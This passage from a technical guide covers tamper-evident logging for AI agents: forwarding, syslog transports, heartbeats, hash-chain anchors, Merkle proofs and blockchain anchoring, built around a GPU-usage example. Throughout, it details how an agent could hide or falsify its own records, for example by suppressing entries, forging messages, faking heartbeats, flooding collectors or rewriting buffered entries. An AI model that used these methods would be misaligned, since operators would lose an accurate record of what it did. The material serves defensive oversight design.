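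The SEC suggested in 2003 that systems should keep a record permanently if nobody had given it a retention period. That default is safe for amounts and job names, but Pirch and colleagues point out that agent logs may also hold sensitive user data, and they recommend being selective about what to log. If a password or a customer's medical details end up in an object under a strict lock, the operator can't remove them until the lock expires.

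It therefore seems best to store the resource figures separately from the full record of prompts and outputs, with a longer retention period. That period should at least cover the slowest check, such as a comparison with a monthly or quarterly invoice. All three services let the operator extend it later, although Azure permits only five extensions of a locked container-level policy.

### An agent with cloud credentials

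An agent whose credentials give it wide permissions on the account could remove a legal hold, shorten an unlocked policy or delete an object in governance mode. It couldn't delete an object under one of the strict locks, but it might be able to hide the object behind a newer version or disable the encryption key. It could also change where the logger sends future entries, which would leave the old records intact but keep job C's entry from being added to them.

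Logging changes to the lock itself can help the operator notice them. Azure logs changes to a container's retention policy, including the user, the time and the new retention period, and keeps the log for as long as the policy exists. This log usually starts only when someone locks the policy, and Azure doesn't keep one for policies on individual versions.

No setting inside a storage account can fully protect the log from the account being closed. At Amazon, closing the account deletes even objects in compliance mode. Microsoft warns that if a customer stops paying, the ordinary contract terms govern how long it keeps the data, even under an active retention policy. An agent that runs up a bill the operator can't pay could therefore put the record of that spending at risk without touching the log.

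The best protection is to keep the log in a separate cloud account that the agent doesn't need for its work. The host then needs only a credential that can add objects but can't delete them, change their retention or manage keys. If the agent found that credential, it could still upload false entries or newer versions of old ones, but it couldn't remove the originals or close the account.

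## What is gained by sending records off the machine at once?

Once a separate machine has stored a log entry, an agent confined to its own host can't change or delete it, even if the agent later becomes administrator there. This is why Schneier and Kelsey thought a host with a constant, fast channel to a trusted machine didn't need to change keys. NIST's catalogue includes a control, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components*, for keeping audit records on a physically different system from the one being audited, so that an attacker who compromises the audited system doesn't also get the records. But the transfer protects an entry only after it leaves the host, so an agent that controls the sender can still send false entries or none.

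### From the event to the stored copy

Suppose job C runs for three hours on ten GPUs. When it ends, the harness creates an entry for 30 GPU-hours and passes it to a forwarder, a program on the host that sends log entries to another machine. The forwarder buffers the entry and sends it to a collector, the program that receives entries on that machine. The collector stores the entry and returns an acknowledgement, and the forwarder then deletes its buffered copy.

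Forwarders need a buffer because the collector is sometimes unreachable. *Reliable Forwarding of syslog Messages with Rsyslog* (Gerhards, 2008) describes how rsyslog, a logging program for Linux, holds unsent entries in memory and writes them to disk only if the memory queue fills up or the program shuts down. Red Hat's *Configuring a remote logging solution* gives the same settings. These settings suit a host with an untrusted agent, since an agent with file access can't normally change the memory of a program that runs under another account. The forwarder in Linux's audit system can also write every entry to disk before sending it (*audisp-remote.conf*, Arch Linux manual page). In that mode, the operator has to protect the queue file as carefully as the log.

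The table shows what an agent could do at each step if the forwarder runs on the agent's host under a separate account. The last column assumes the agent has credentials with broad permissions over the collector and its storage.

| Step | File access | Administrator access | Account access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | give the harness false figures, or alter the harness if its files are writable | invent entries or suppress them | nothing |
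| Local buffer | alter queue files that its account may write | alter or delete anything in the buffer | nothing |
| Transmission | send messages of its own, if the collector accepts them | stop, redirect or imitate the forwarder | switch off the collector |
| Acknowledgement | nothing | make the forwarder treat unsent entries as delivered | make the collector acknowledge entries that it discards |
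| Storage | nothing | nothing | alter or delete entries that no lock protects |

### Observing from outside the host

A collector outside the host can also create the entries itself. A proxy between the harness and the model provider can count the tokens in each request and reply. A gateway can record each tool call that passes through it. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can record the whole machine's processor time and network traffic. The entries are then created, buffered and sent where an agent with administrator access to its host cannot reach them.

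Each of these observers misses something. A hypervisor can show how busy a machine was, but not whether anyone had approved the job. A gateway misses any action that bypasses it, as happened when Kodathala left two agent systems' built-in tools switched on. His remedies include restricting the agent host's outgoing connections and using a broker to keep secret keys on the gateway's side. If only the gateway held the key to the GPU cluster, the agent could not start job C without creating an entry. But by default, Kodathala's gateway only allows or denies calls, and the agent's own software carries out the allowed ones. The gateway's log might therefore show that the agent asked to run job C, but not that the job used 30 GPU-hours.

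The observer also has to be outside everything the agent might take over. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's agents took over a virtual machine. A collector on that machine would have been outside their sandbox, but they could still have reached it.

An agent can still send misleading records to a protected collector. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) store agents' traces in an isolated, append-only environment. Agents can send events to it but can't read or change earlier ones. A language model inspects selected actions before they run. Zhang, Yang and Xu acknowledge that a malicious agent can try to leave "a clean-looking trace", and that a compromised agent may record misleading reasoning to hide its intent.

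Zhang and colleagues' system detected 72.8% of harmful runs on a public benchmark. That figure measures how well the auditor reads an intact trace, since they assume that attackers cannot delete or modify events or falsify their origin. They didn't test whether an agent could break the isolation.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between an event and the moment its record is out of the agent's reach. If an agent produces r entries a second and the forwarder sends a batch every w seconds, up to r × w entries are within the agent's reach just before each batch is sent. At 2 entries a second, sending every 60 seconds leaves up to 120 entries exposed, while sending every second leaves up to 2.

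These figures assume that entries leave the machine as soon as the forwarder sends them. Gerhards and Lonvick (2010) warn in *Transmission of Syslog Messages over TCP* that TCP may hold data in a buffer for a relatively long time while waiting to fill a packet. Administrators can shorten this delay by adjusting timers.

An outage widens the window much more. If the collector is unreachable for ten minutes, 1,200 entries accumulate on the host. The manual page for Linux's audit forwarder gives a default queue of 2,048 entries, which would fill in about 17 minutes at this rate. The sample settings in CentOS's *audisp-remote* allow 10,240, which would take about 85 minutes to fill. A longer queue loses fewer entries in an ordinary fault, but it leaves more on the host, where an agent with administrator access can rewrite them.

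Sending records more often has limits, because a program can act in much less than a second. An agent with administrator access could run a script that starts a short job, waits for the job's entry to appear in the buffer and deletes the entry within milliseconds. The operator can prevent this by having a gateway store a record of each request, out of the agent's reach, before allowing the request to proceed.

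How soon the logging program creates the entry also matters. If the harness logs job C only when it ends, the agent has three hours to disable the forwarder. Suppose the harness instead logs the start and then the usage every ten minutes, and the agent gains administrator access after one hour. By then the collector has a record of 10 GPU-hours, so the agent can hide only the remaining 20.

### What the connection guarantees

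Many systems send log entries as syslog messages. *The Syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2009) defines the current standard format for these messages. They can be sent over different kinds of connection, and the choice determines whether anyone would notice a lost or forged entry.

The simplest choice is UDP, which sends each message as a separate packet without waiting for a reply. Okmianski (2009), in *Transmission of Syslog Messages over UDP*, warns that this method can't detect or correct losses, and that the collector can't verify who sent a message. An attacker could stop an important program and then forge a message that it had restarted. In the GPU example, an agent with only file access could send a false report that job C ended after six minutes and used 1 GPU-hour, without touching the log or the forwarder.

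TCP resends lost packets, but can still lose log entries when a connection breaks. As rsyslog's *How reliable should reliable logging be?* explains, the forwarder treats an entry as sent once the operating system accepts it. If the connection then fails, the operating system can't report to the forwarder which data never arrived.

TLS, the encryption used for secure websites, can protect a TCP connection. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Transport Mapping for Syslog* (Miao, Ma and Salowey, 2009) uses it to keep messages confidential, detect changes made in transit and identify both ends by certificate. If the collector checks certificates, an agent without the forwarder's private key cannot pose as the forwarder.

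TLS protects only one hop at a time, so any intermediate machine that relays entries can read and alter them. TLS also doesn't check the content of entries. Miao and colleagues point out that the identity in the certificate need not match the host name in the message. A collector should therefore label each entry with the identity from the certificate, or one host could submit entries under another's name. Miao and colleagues' method has no acknowledgements from the receiving logging program, so after a break in the connection, a forwarder can't always determine which entries arrived.

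The Reliable Event Logging Protocol, or RELP, adds these acknowledgements. It numbers each message and the collector confirms each one, so the forwarder can resend any that are unconfirmed. According to rsyslog's *RELP*, no message is lost in transit, but a few may arrive twice after a connection breaks. A second copy of job B's entry would raise the week's total from 130 to 190 GPU-hours. The collector can discard the copy if each entry has a unique, permanent number.

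An acknowledgement may not mean that the collector has stored the entry. If the collector acknowledges an entry and then loses power before writing it to disk, the forwarder may already have deleted the only other copy. The developers' notes in Debian's *RELP* put confirmation after a successful database write "far away in the future". Newer versions may differ, so an operator should check what an acknowledgement confirms.

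Long messages create another risk. Okmianski's standard only requires collectors to accept messages of up to 480 bytes over IPv4, the older version of the internet protocol, and the required minimum with TLS is 2,048 bytes. A collector may cut or discard anything longer. Gerhards warns that attackers can use this to hide information and advises putting important details first. If the amount came last, an agent could give job C a very long name and push "30 GPU-hours" off the end of the message.

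### Adding without reading or deleting

The forwarder needs credentials to reach the collector, and an agent with administrator access can use them, so these credentials should only allow adding entries. A syslog connection already has this limit because it has no command to read or delete stored entries. With a cloud log service, the operator has to set the permissions and can easily grant too much by reusing a general-purpose key.

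Blocking deletion protects old entries. Blocking the agent from reading the collector's copy also helps, because the agent could otherwise check which of its actions were logged.

A credential that can only add entries may still let an agent destroy old ones indirectly. Gerhards notes that an attacker can fill a collector's disk with false messages. If the collector overwrites its oldest entries when the disk is full, those messages will replace genuine records. An agent sending 1,000 entries a second could replace everything in a million-entry log in under 17 minutes. The collector should limit how much each sender can store, and should raise an alarm when a sender reaches its limit instead of overwriting old entries.

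An agent with only file access should not be able to use the forwarder's credentials. Linux's audit forwarder can require its key for Kerberos, a system for authenticating users and machines, to be in a file that only the administrator can read. An operator can also make the collector accept connections only from network ports below 1024, which ordinary programs on the host can't use. The operator must set these protections up, because by default the forwarder uses an unencrypted connection and any available port.

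The collector should run in an account that neither the agent nor the people who deploy it can administer. If the same developer manages both the agent and the collector, the agent may find the collector's credentials in a settings file or an open session. A separate team would keep them on other machines. Separation also matters when the agent isn't to blame. If a team has to explain why its agent used 130 GPU-hours instead of 100, someone else should control the record.

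Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz object that remote logging "just shifts the problem elsewhere", because attackers can go after the log server next. They suggest that the server could use their file system, SealFS, to protect its clients' logs. A log server can be easier to secure than an agent's host, since it can run far fewer programs and never needs to execute anything the agent writes. But if many agents send their logs to one server, whoever takes it over can alter all of those logs.

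### When the entries stop

An agent that can't change entries at the collector may still prevent new ones from arriving. Gerhards's standard includes an optional sequence number, which begins at 1 when the logging function starts and rises by 1 with each message. Like any numbering, it doesn't reveal that the last message is missing. Restarting the logging program also resets the number to 1, which could hide the loss of the last messages before the restart. A number that continues across restarts, such as an entry's position in a hash chain, would reveal that loss.

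Regular heartbeat messages, like Holt's metronome entries, show when a sender has gone silent. In *Trying to understand audisp-remote network behavior*, Grubb (2022) advised users of Linux's audit forwarder to turn on heartbeats so that each end can notice when the other disappears. A user replied that heartbeats were off by default, which suggested that only unusual setups needed them, and Grubb offered to add a recommendation to the manual page. That month's version of the page recommends setting the heartbeat interval to half the collector's idle limit, so if the collector closes a connection after 60 idle seconds, the forwarder should send a heartbeat every 30.

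A heartbeat is more useful if it includes the number of entries so far. A count of three when the collector has only two entries shows that job C's entry is missing, even though it was the last. An agent with administrator access can defeat this check by running its own forwarder that sends regular heartbeats with a count of two. Heartbeats can reveal a broken link, a crashed program or a crude attempt to stop the log, but not an agent that imitates normal operation.

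Gerhards describes a similar attack by an outsider. The attacker records a machine's normal messages, disconnects the machine and replays the messages with new timestamps, so administrators see ordinary activity from a machine that is no longer connected. Signing the messages would prevent the attacker from changing the timestamps, but an agent that controls the host could use the signing key.

When entries stop arriving, the cause may be unclear. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz note that an attacker can cut the connection and make it look like an accident, for instance by overloading a nearby service until the network collapses. Mistakes can look much the same. Gerhards mentions administrators who accidentally sent their logs to the wrong machine. If that machine accepts the messages, the real collector receives nothing, and even a reliable connection won't reveal the mistake to the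 sender.

A second collector makes faults easier to locate. In rsyslog, each destination can have its own queue, so a failure at one collector doesn't delay entries to the other. If one collector stops receiving entries and the other doesn't, the fault is probably at the first collector or on the path to it. If both stop receiving entries from one host at the same time but still receive them from others, the problem is probably near that host, though this doesn't show whether the agent caused it.

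Once the link returns, the buffered entries arrive together. The collector can check that they continue the hash chain from the last entry it received, but an agent with administrator access could have rewritten the whole batch before sending it. The collector should add its own arrival time to each entry so that the operator can see which ones were held on the host during the outage. Arrival times can also expose a false clock. If the agent sets its clock a day ahead before running job C, an entry dated Monday will arrive on Sunday.

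### Stopping or continuing

The operator has to decide in advance what happens when the host can't reach the collector. The agent could stop until the connection returns, or keep working while its entries wait on the host, where it may be able to change them. rsyslog's documentation describes the same choice for any program that writes logs, including when the disk holding a local log fills up.

Security rules for important systems often favour shutting down when audit logging fails. The NIST control in Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures* requires an organisation to choose a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a mode with reduced functions, unless it has another way to log. A rule in ATO Pathways' *Configure audispd's Plugin network_failure_action On Network Failure* puts a Linux machine that can't send its audit records into single-user mode, where an administrator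 can repair it but normal services don't run. The rule allows a different setting where availability matters more than logging every action. Under the rules listed in ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur*, application servers must shut down by default, while services that authenticate users must store records locally until the connection returns.

The default network failure action in Linux's audit forwarder is "stop", which stops only the forwarder. It exits after three failed attempts or five seconds spent on one record, and the rest of the machine keeps running. An agent that could block the connection for a few seconds might therefore stop records from being copied off the machine until someone restarts the forwarder. To stop the machine itself, the operator has to choose "single" or "halt".

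Stopping when records can't be logged has caused serious outages. In an IETF mailing-list thread titled *Syslog message to Remote Rerver*, one participant recalls servers that failed because their logging program was stuck trying to reach an unavailable log server and every other process had to wait for it. Attackers can also trigger a stop deliberately. Windows has a setting that shuts down the computer when it can't log security events, and Microsoft's *Audit* warns that an attacker could generate a flood of events to force a shutdown. If agents share a collector, one agent could halt all the others by overloading it.

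Waiting for each entry to reach disk also slows logging. The rsyslog project estimates that a modest machine can handle 400,000 entries a second with buffering, but fewer than 100 if it waits for each entry to reach a spinning disk, and about 4,000 with a fast solid-state drive. These limits would be severe for a busy web server but would barely affect an agent that produces 2 entries a second.

Stopping an agent is also less drastic than stopping a server. The harness can pause between tool calls, keep the conversation and resume later, while the host continues to run. The operator still loses time, and a pause halfway through a task might leave a database or files in an inconsistent state. A pause doesn't end jobs the agent has already started elsewhere, so job C could continue to use ten GPUs while the agent waits. An agent with administrator access could remove a pause enforced by its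 own harness, so a gateway or the GPU cluster should enforce the pause instead.

The operator can also let the agent continue with limited permissions during an outage. The agent might be allowed to read files and finish calculations but not start paid jobs, or it might be allowed to start jobs up to a small limit. For example, the GPU cluster could enforce an allowance of 5 GPU-hours of new work per outage. An agent that can cause outages could use the allowance repeatedly, so the cluster should restore it only after someone has checked the log entries from the previous outage.

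## What does lodging a fingerprint with an outsider add?

To anchor a log, a program sends only the head of its hash chain and the number of entries to a party that the agent cannot influence. After that, nobody can swap in a different version of the log as it stood at that moment without being noticed. An anchor is tiny compared with a full off-host copy and reveals none of the entries, but nobody can rebuild a lost log from it.

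### Anchors for the three jobs

In the GPU example, the chain's fingerprints after jobs A, B and C are 7c1e, b490 and 2fa8. The table compares an anchor taken after job B with one taken after job C. In both cases, the agent is assumed to repair the chain after every change, so the log looks consistent.

| What the agent does | Anchor after job B: "b490, 2 entries" | Anchor after job C: "2fa8, 3 entries" |
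|---|---|---|
| Cuts job B from 60 to 30 GPU-hours | exposes it, because entry 2 now has 51d7 | exposes it, because entry 3 now has 98c4 |
| Cuts job C from 30 to 3 GPU-hours | misses it, because entry 2 still has b490 | exposes it, because entry 3 now has e63d |
| Deletes job C | misses it, because entry 2 still has b490 | exposes it, because there is no entry 3 |

With only the earlier anchor, the operator could not detect that job C's entry had been changed or removed. With the later anchor, the operator can detect changes to any of the three jobs' entries, even if the agent has administrator access.

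A single anchor shows that something in the first three entries changed, but not which entry. Regular anchors narrow this down. If the operator has one from after each job and the agent altered the entry for job B, 7c1e still matches and b490 doesn't, so the earliest change is in entry 2.

Like write-once storage, an anchor preserves a false entry as faithfully as a true one. An agent that controls the host could also use its credentials to lodge a second anchor after rewriting the log, so the outside party must keep every anchor it receives. Two anchors with different heads for the same number of entries then show that someone rewrote the log. In Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the earlier anchor and treat a later conflicting one as evidence of misbehaviour.

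### The time between anchors

The agent can still rewrite anything logged since the last anchor if no off-host copy exists. With hourly anchors and 2 entries a second, that is up to 7,200 entries.

Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, suggests immediately anchoring important events, such as human approvals and calls to outside tools, and anchoring routine ones in periodic batches. The log in the GPU example has only three entries a week, so the operator could easily anchor each one as soon as the program writes it.

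Brömme also explains that an anchor proves the record existed by the time it was anchored, but the event it describes may have happened earlier or not at all. Suppose the agent invents an approval on Saturday and dates it Wednesday. If Thursday's anchor covers two entries and the approval is the third, the operator can tell that someone added it after that anchor.

### Proving one entry without showing the rest

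A verifier checking one entry against the head of a hash chain has to process every entry after it. This is awkward if, for instance, a customer is entitled to check job B but not to see the other jobs. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in his 1979 doctoral thesis, solves this by combining fingerprints in pairs.

The logging program first computes a fingerprint for each entry. It then hashes these fingerprints in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one fingerprint, the root, remains. If a, b and c are the fingerprints of the entries for jobs A, B and C, the tree is:

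g = H(a, b)

root = H(g, c)

The operator anchors the root and the number of entries. To prove that job B is in the log, the operator gives the customer the entry and the fingerprints a and c. The customer computes b from the entry, then g, then the root, and compares the result with the anchored root. This is an *inclusion proof*. The operator should add random data to each entry before hashing it, or the customer could work out job A's amount by hashing likely entries until one produces fingerprint a.

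A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, in the same order. On Wednesday the tree held two entries and its root was g. To prove on Sunday that those entries are unchanged, the operator supplies the fingerprint c. A verifier who kept g computes H(g, c) and checks that it equals Sunday's root. If the agent had cut job B's entry to 30 GPU-hours in the meantime, it could not find any fingerprint that, hashed with g, produces Sunday's root.

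These proofs stay short because each level of the tree has half as many fingerprints as the level below. A million entries need about 20 levels, since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576. An inclusion proof needs one 32-byte fingerprint per level, or 640 bytes in total, and doubling the log adds one more fingerprint. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives a limit for consistency proofs that works out to 21 fingerprints for a million entries.

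In 2009, Crosby and Wallach tested a tree of this kind on a log of 80 million events in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 KB of data, compared with about 800 MB for a hash chain. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, far more than a single agent is likely to produce.

The saving in size matters less when a log covers only one agent. At 2 entries a second, a week's log has about 1.2 million entries, and their fingerprints take up less than 40 MB. A tree is more useful when many agents share a log, or when outsiders are allowed to see only some of the entries.

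Crosby and Wallach also extended the tree so that a verifier can check search results. Each node stores a value computed from the nodes below it, such as the largest payment in that part of a bank's log. If each node stored the most GPU-hours used by any job below it, an operator could ask the log server for every logged job above 20 GPU-hours and check that the server hadn't left any out.

### When a log keeper shows two histories

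The best-known logs built on Merkle trees belong to Certificate Transparency, a system for detecting wrongly issued website certificates. Browsers use these certificates to confirm they have reached the right site, so one issued to the wrong party could help an impostor. Certificate issuers submit their certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed, time-stamped receipt. Website owners can then search the logs for certificates they never requested. If a log has signed a receipt but can't later produce an inclusion proof, the receipt is evidence against the log's operator.

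The designers want browsers to eventually refuse certificates that aren't in a log, which would give issuers a strong reason to submit them. A GPU cluster could similarly refuse to start job C without a receipt from the log.

Inclusion and consistency proofs don't stop a log keeper from maintaining two logs. A company that keeps the GPU log could show the agent's operator a version with 130 GPU-hours and the cluster's owner a version with 100. Each version would have its own root, and every proof either party requested would pass. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their standard. They leave the remedy to other mechanisms and say that, until those exist, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

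The operator and the cluster's owner can discover the deception by comparing roots. If both roots cover the same number of entries, they must be identical for the histories to agree. If one covers more entries, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two roots, which the log keeper cannot produce if the histories differ. If the log keeper signed both roots, it can hardly deny issuing them unless it claims that someone stole its key.

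*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that a verifier who has seen one version of a log will accept only later versions that extend it. A log keeper who shows a verifier a false history therefore has to maintain it for that verifier indefinitely, and any later comparison with another verifier's root would expose it.

But someone has to make the comparison. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one honest auditor and require clients to forward each new root to auditors immediately. They point out that a log keeper who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries it covers. Auditors don't have to check every root, as long as the log keeper can't predict which ones they will skip.

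### The choice of outside party

Time-stamping services are the oldest kind of outside party considered here. Haber and Stornetta wanted to make it difficult to give a digital document a false date, so they proposed a service that uses hashes to link each time stamp to earlier ones. Even the service then can't easily insert a backdated stamp later. The service can also publish its latest fingerprint, and Crosby and Wallach give the example of a newspaper. Readers keep copies, so nobody can secretly change the printed fingerprint.

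Many current services follow a simpler standard, RFC 3161, which Adams (2001) set out in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. The service receives the log's fingerprint but never the log itself, adds the time and a unique number, and returns a signed token. It must use a trustworthy source of time.

The token goes back to whoever requested it, so the operator also has to decide where to keep it. If the only copy is beside the log, an agent that rewrites the log can delete the token and request a new one. The new token would have a later time, but the operator would notice only if they knew when the original was issued. Sending a copy of each token to a separate account avoids this.

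| Outside party | What a verifier trusts it to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamping service | keep accurate time and protect its signing key | the agent deletes tokens that nobody has copied |
| Transparency log | stay available and show everyone the same history | nobody compares roots |
| Public blockchain | keep running and never reverse a settled transaction | the verifier looks at the wrong account |
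| Second organisation | keep every anchor and not help anyone falsify the log | it closes, loses the anchors or has a reason to lie |

A second organisation could be a customer, an auditor or an insurer. It needs no special technology, since it only has to store the number of log records, the latest fingerprint and the date. The open-source package halo-record runs inside an agent and writes a hash-chained log of the agent's actions, and a "witness" fills this role by periodically storing the record count and latest fingerprint.

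Help Net Security's *Halo-record* explains that a witness run by the company that operates the agent proves nothing to that company's customers. The company could delete an embarrassing day's records, rebuild the chain and change its witness to match. But if the operator only wants to detect changes by its agent, its own witness is enough, provided the agent can't reach it. One example command on PyPI's *halo-record* page stores the witness in a local file. An agent that could write to both the log and the witness file could rewrite them together.

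The package's author, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in persuading companies to use outside witnesses. His reasoning applies no matter who provides the witness. Neither page gives measurements of how much the package slows an agent down.

### Costs for an agent's host

Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, has the most detailed measurements of the 2026 systems. It chains the agent's events and groups them into batches, typically of 100. Each batch t has a Merkle root M<sub>t</sub>, which the recorder combines with the previous batch's result:

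R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub>, R<sub>t−1</sub>)

The recorder then sends the 32-byte value R<sub>t</sub> to a public blockchain, with a fingerprint of the previous value. If someone deletes a whole batch, the fingerprint sent with the next batch's value no longer matches the batch before it.

Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain JSON logging. The system therefore adds about 27 microseconds, though the paper gives the total of about 48 as the added time. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch, which required the recorder to build the tree and sign a blockchain transaction. These times exclude the wait for the network, which the researchers expect to happen in the background. Most of the events were synthetic, but the pattern was similar when the researchers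 replayed 38 events from real coding-agent runs.

Fees depend on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work of 100 anchors on a test network and multiplied it by assumed prices. On Ethereum, one anchor would cost about $6.89. On a layer-2 network, which bundles transactions before settling them on Ethereum, it would cost about a quarter of a cent. For an agent that writes 2 entries a second, those prices give the following weekly costs:

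| Time between anchors | Entries open to rewriting | Weekly cost, layer 2 | Weekly cost, Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 100 | $28 | $83,000 |
| 1 hour | 7,200 | $0.39 | $1,160 |
| 1 day | 172,800 | $0.02 | $48 |

Ethereum itself is therefore impractical for frequent anchors, while a layer-2 network would be cheap even at one anchor a minute. Many layer-2 networks rely on a single operator to order transactions. If that operator fails or refuses an anchor, the recorder can submit it through Ethereum instead, but the agent then has longer to rewrite its recent entries. The recorder doesn't stop the agent while the blockchain is unavailable.

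*NovaFabric* packages the record of a whole agent run, signs the package, obtains an RFC 3161 time stamp and enters the package in a Merkle log. Independent witnesses also sign the log's roots, which makes it harder for the log keeper to show different histories to different people. In a test with 314 machines in ten regions, the system lost no packages, but it accepted at most 61.6 upload requests a second, and the slowest 1% took at least 26.8 seconds. These figures describe uploads, so they don't show how much the time stamps or witness signatures slow the system.

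In NovaFabric, the agent's machine writes events to a local queue, and a separate collector signs them later. This keeps logging from slowing the agent, but the queue is as exposed as any other local buffer. If the queue fills up, NovaFabric drops or summarises events rather than blocking the agent's work.

### What the anchors detected

Agent Flight Recorder protects only entries from before a takeover of the host. Even for those, Bindschaedler and colleagues say that at least one of three conditions must hold:

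- the anchors on the blockchain remain available and unchanged;
- the verifier's keys and any outside monitoring systems are uncompromised;
- a copy of the log from before the takeover exists on another machine.

The paper acknowledges that the first condition isn't always enough, because the agent may have destroyed every copy of the log.

The paper explicitly excludes completeness, and anchoring doesn't change that, because an anchor can't reveal an event that the recorder never received. As a future improvement, the researchers suggest running the tool-call gateway in protected hardware, so that outsiders could check that it was running the published software.

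The system was tested by editing, deleting and reordering events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last event, which had no event after it. Adding Merkle trees raised detection to 100%. This result depends on the log's length, because 10,000 events fill exactly 100 batches and leave none in an unfinished batch. In a log of 10,050 events, no root would yet cover the last 50. According to the paper, detecting the removal of entries from the end of the log after a takeover requires copies on another machine.

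Anchoring made a difference in only one of the four tests, the one where the log had two conflicting histories. Without anchors, both histories looked valid and the verifier detected none of the ten cases. When it could compare them with the anchored roots, it detected all ten. This strongly supports keeping roots outside the host, but the test would have worked the same way with roots stored by an auditor.

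*NovaFabric* rejected all three kinds of tampering that its developer tested. Its guarantees depend on trusting more parties, including the time-stamping service, the log's operator, the witnesses and whoever holds the signing key. The developer designed the exported records so that outsiders can verify them with standard tools, but no independent verifier has tried yet.

### When a blockchain is worth using

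Bindschaedler and colleagues say that blockchain anchoring was the only configuration they evaluated that let a neutral third party verify the log without agreeing on an intermediary beforehand. That is true, but none of the other configurations had an anchor. The researchers didn't test a time-stamping service, a transparency log or signed fingerprints sent to another company, so their results can't show that a blockchain works better than these.

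Their recommendations are more modest. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If two organisations have already agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a public blockchain. They recommend a public blockchain when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to hold the anchors.

Even with a blockchain, the verifier has to know which account belongs to the recorder, and the operator supplies that information separately. An operator could keep two logs, anchor them from two accounts and give each party a different account to check. To detect this, the parties would have to compare what they were told, as they would with any other log keeper. They also need a way to get the log entries and proofs, since the blockchain stores neither.

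The case for a blockchain is even weaker in Brömme's design, which is a proposal without measurements. It describes a "black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, that anchors fingerprints of agents' messages, approvals and tool calls on a blockchain. But Brömme says time-stamping services, transparency logs or ledgers with restricted membership could serve the same purpose, if their users state what they are trusting. The important requirement is that the anchors are outside the systems the agent can influence.

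In the GPU example, the operator wants to know whether its own agent changed the log. An anchor in a separate account that the agent can't use would let the operator check this as reliably as one on a blockchain. If the cluster's owner also needs protection against the operator, the two companies can send each other the head and entry count after every job. A blockchain becomes useful if a third company that had no part in that exchange later disputes the record and trusts neither of them.

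## Can a log that passes every check still be false or incomplete?

A log can pass every check and still leave out job C or give the wrong amount for it, because hash chains, signatures and anchors protect only what someone wrote down. To find the error, the operator needs an independent record of the same events, from a writer that neither the agent nor its harness controls. A study from September 2026 found that comparing the two records works well, at least on short coding tasks.

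### Why integrity doesn't imply completeness

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves, under a simple model, that a log can pass every check and still be missing entries. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log and may sign it. The audited party can leave out actions but never invents them. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't change their records. An auditor then judges a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

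Suppose the claim is that someone approved every GPU job the agent ran. The auditor has to distinguish between two possible weeks.

| | Week without job C | Week with job C |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that ran | A and B, both approved | A and B, both approved, and C, unapproved |
| Entries in the signed log | A and B | A and B |
| Anchor | b490, 2 entries | b490, 2 entries |
| The claim is | true | false |

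The log, signatures and anchor are identical in both weeks, so the auditor has to reach the same verdict for both. That verdict can only be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if job C ran and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't.

More generally, by the paper's Corollary 3, signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the submitted entries can't justify the verdict "supported" if a violation could always have happened without changing any independent record. The logging program computes the anchor from the signed entries alone, so an omitted job changes neither the entries nor the anchor, and anchoring every minute instead of every day wouldn't reveal the omission.

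If the GPU cluster keeps its own list of jobs, the auditor can use that independent record to tell the two weeks apart. But the list supports the claim only if the agent had no way to run a job without the job appearing on it.

The proof doesn't cover invented or altered entries, because in its model the audited party never fabricates an action. In practice, entries that are false when written pass the same checks as true ones.

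Financial auditors check separately whether recorded transactions happened and whether any transactions are missing from the books. To find missing ones, they start from an outside source, such as a third party's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the books. An agent's log is harder to test this way because, by default, nobody else records the agent's actions.

### One violation can refute a claim

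An auditor needs much less evidence to refute a claim such as "someone approved every job" than to support it. If the cluster's records show job C and a complete approval log contains no approval for it, the claim is false, even if the records of jobs A and B are lost. To support the claim, the auditor would need records complete enough to show any unapproved job, and would have to check every job in them.

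If every entry in the log is genuine, the agent used at least the total GPU-hours recorded. A total of 130 therefore shows that the agent exceeded a limit of 100, but a total of 100 doesn't support the claim that it stayed within the limit, because the log may be missing another job.

An auditor can't always treat a missing approval as a violation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* illustrates this with invented records from a firm whose agent emails documents. For one email, the server that issues approvals has lost its log for the relevant hour. No approval survives, but one may have been issued, so the verdict is "undecidable". The lost log is a separate failure that the auditor should report.

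In another part of the example, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The operator would be similarly unsure about job C if the GPU cluster recorded it under an account that people also use.

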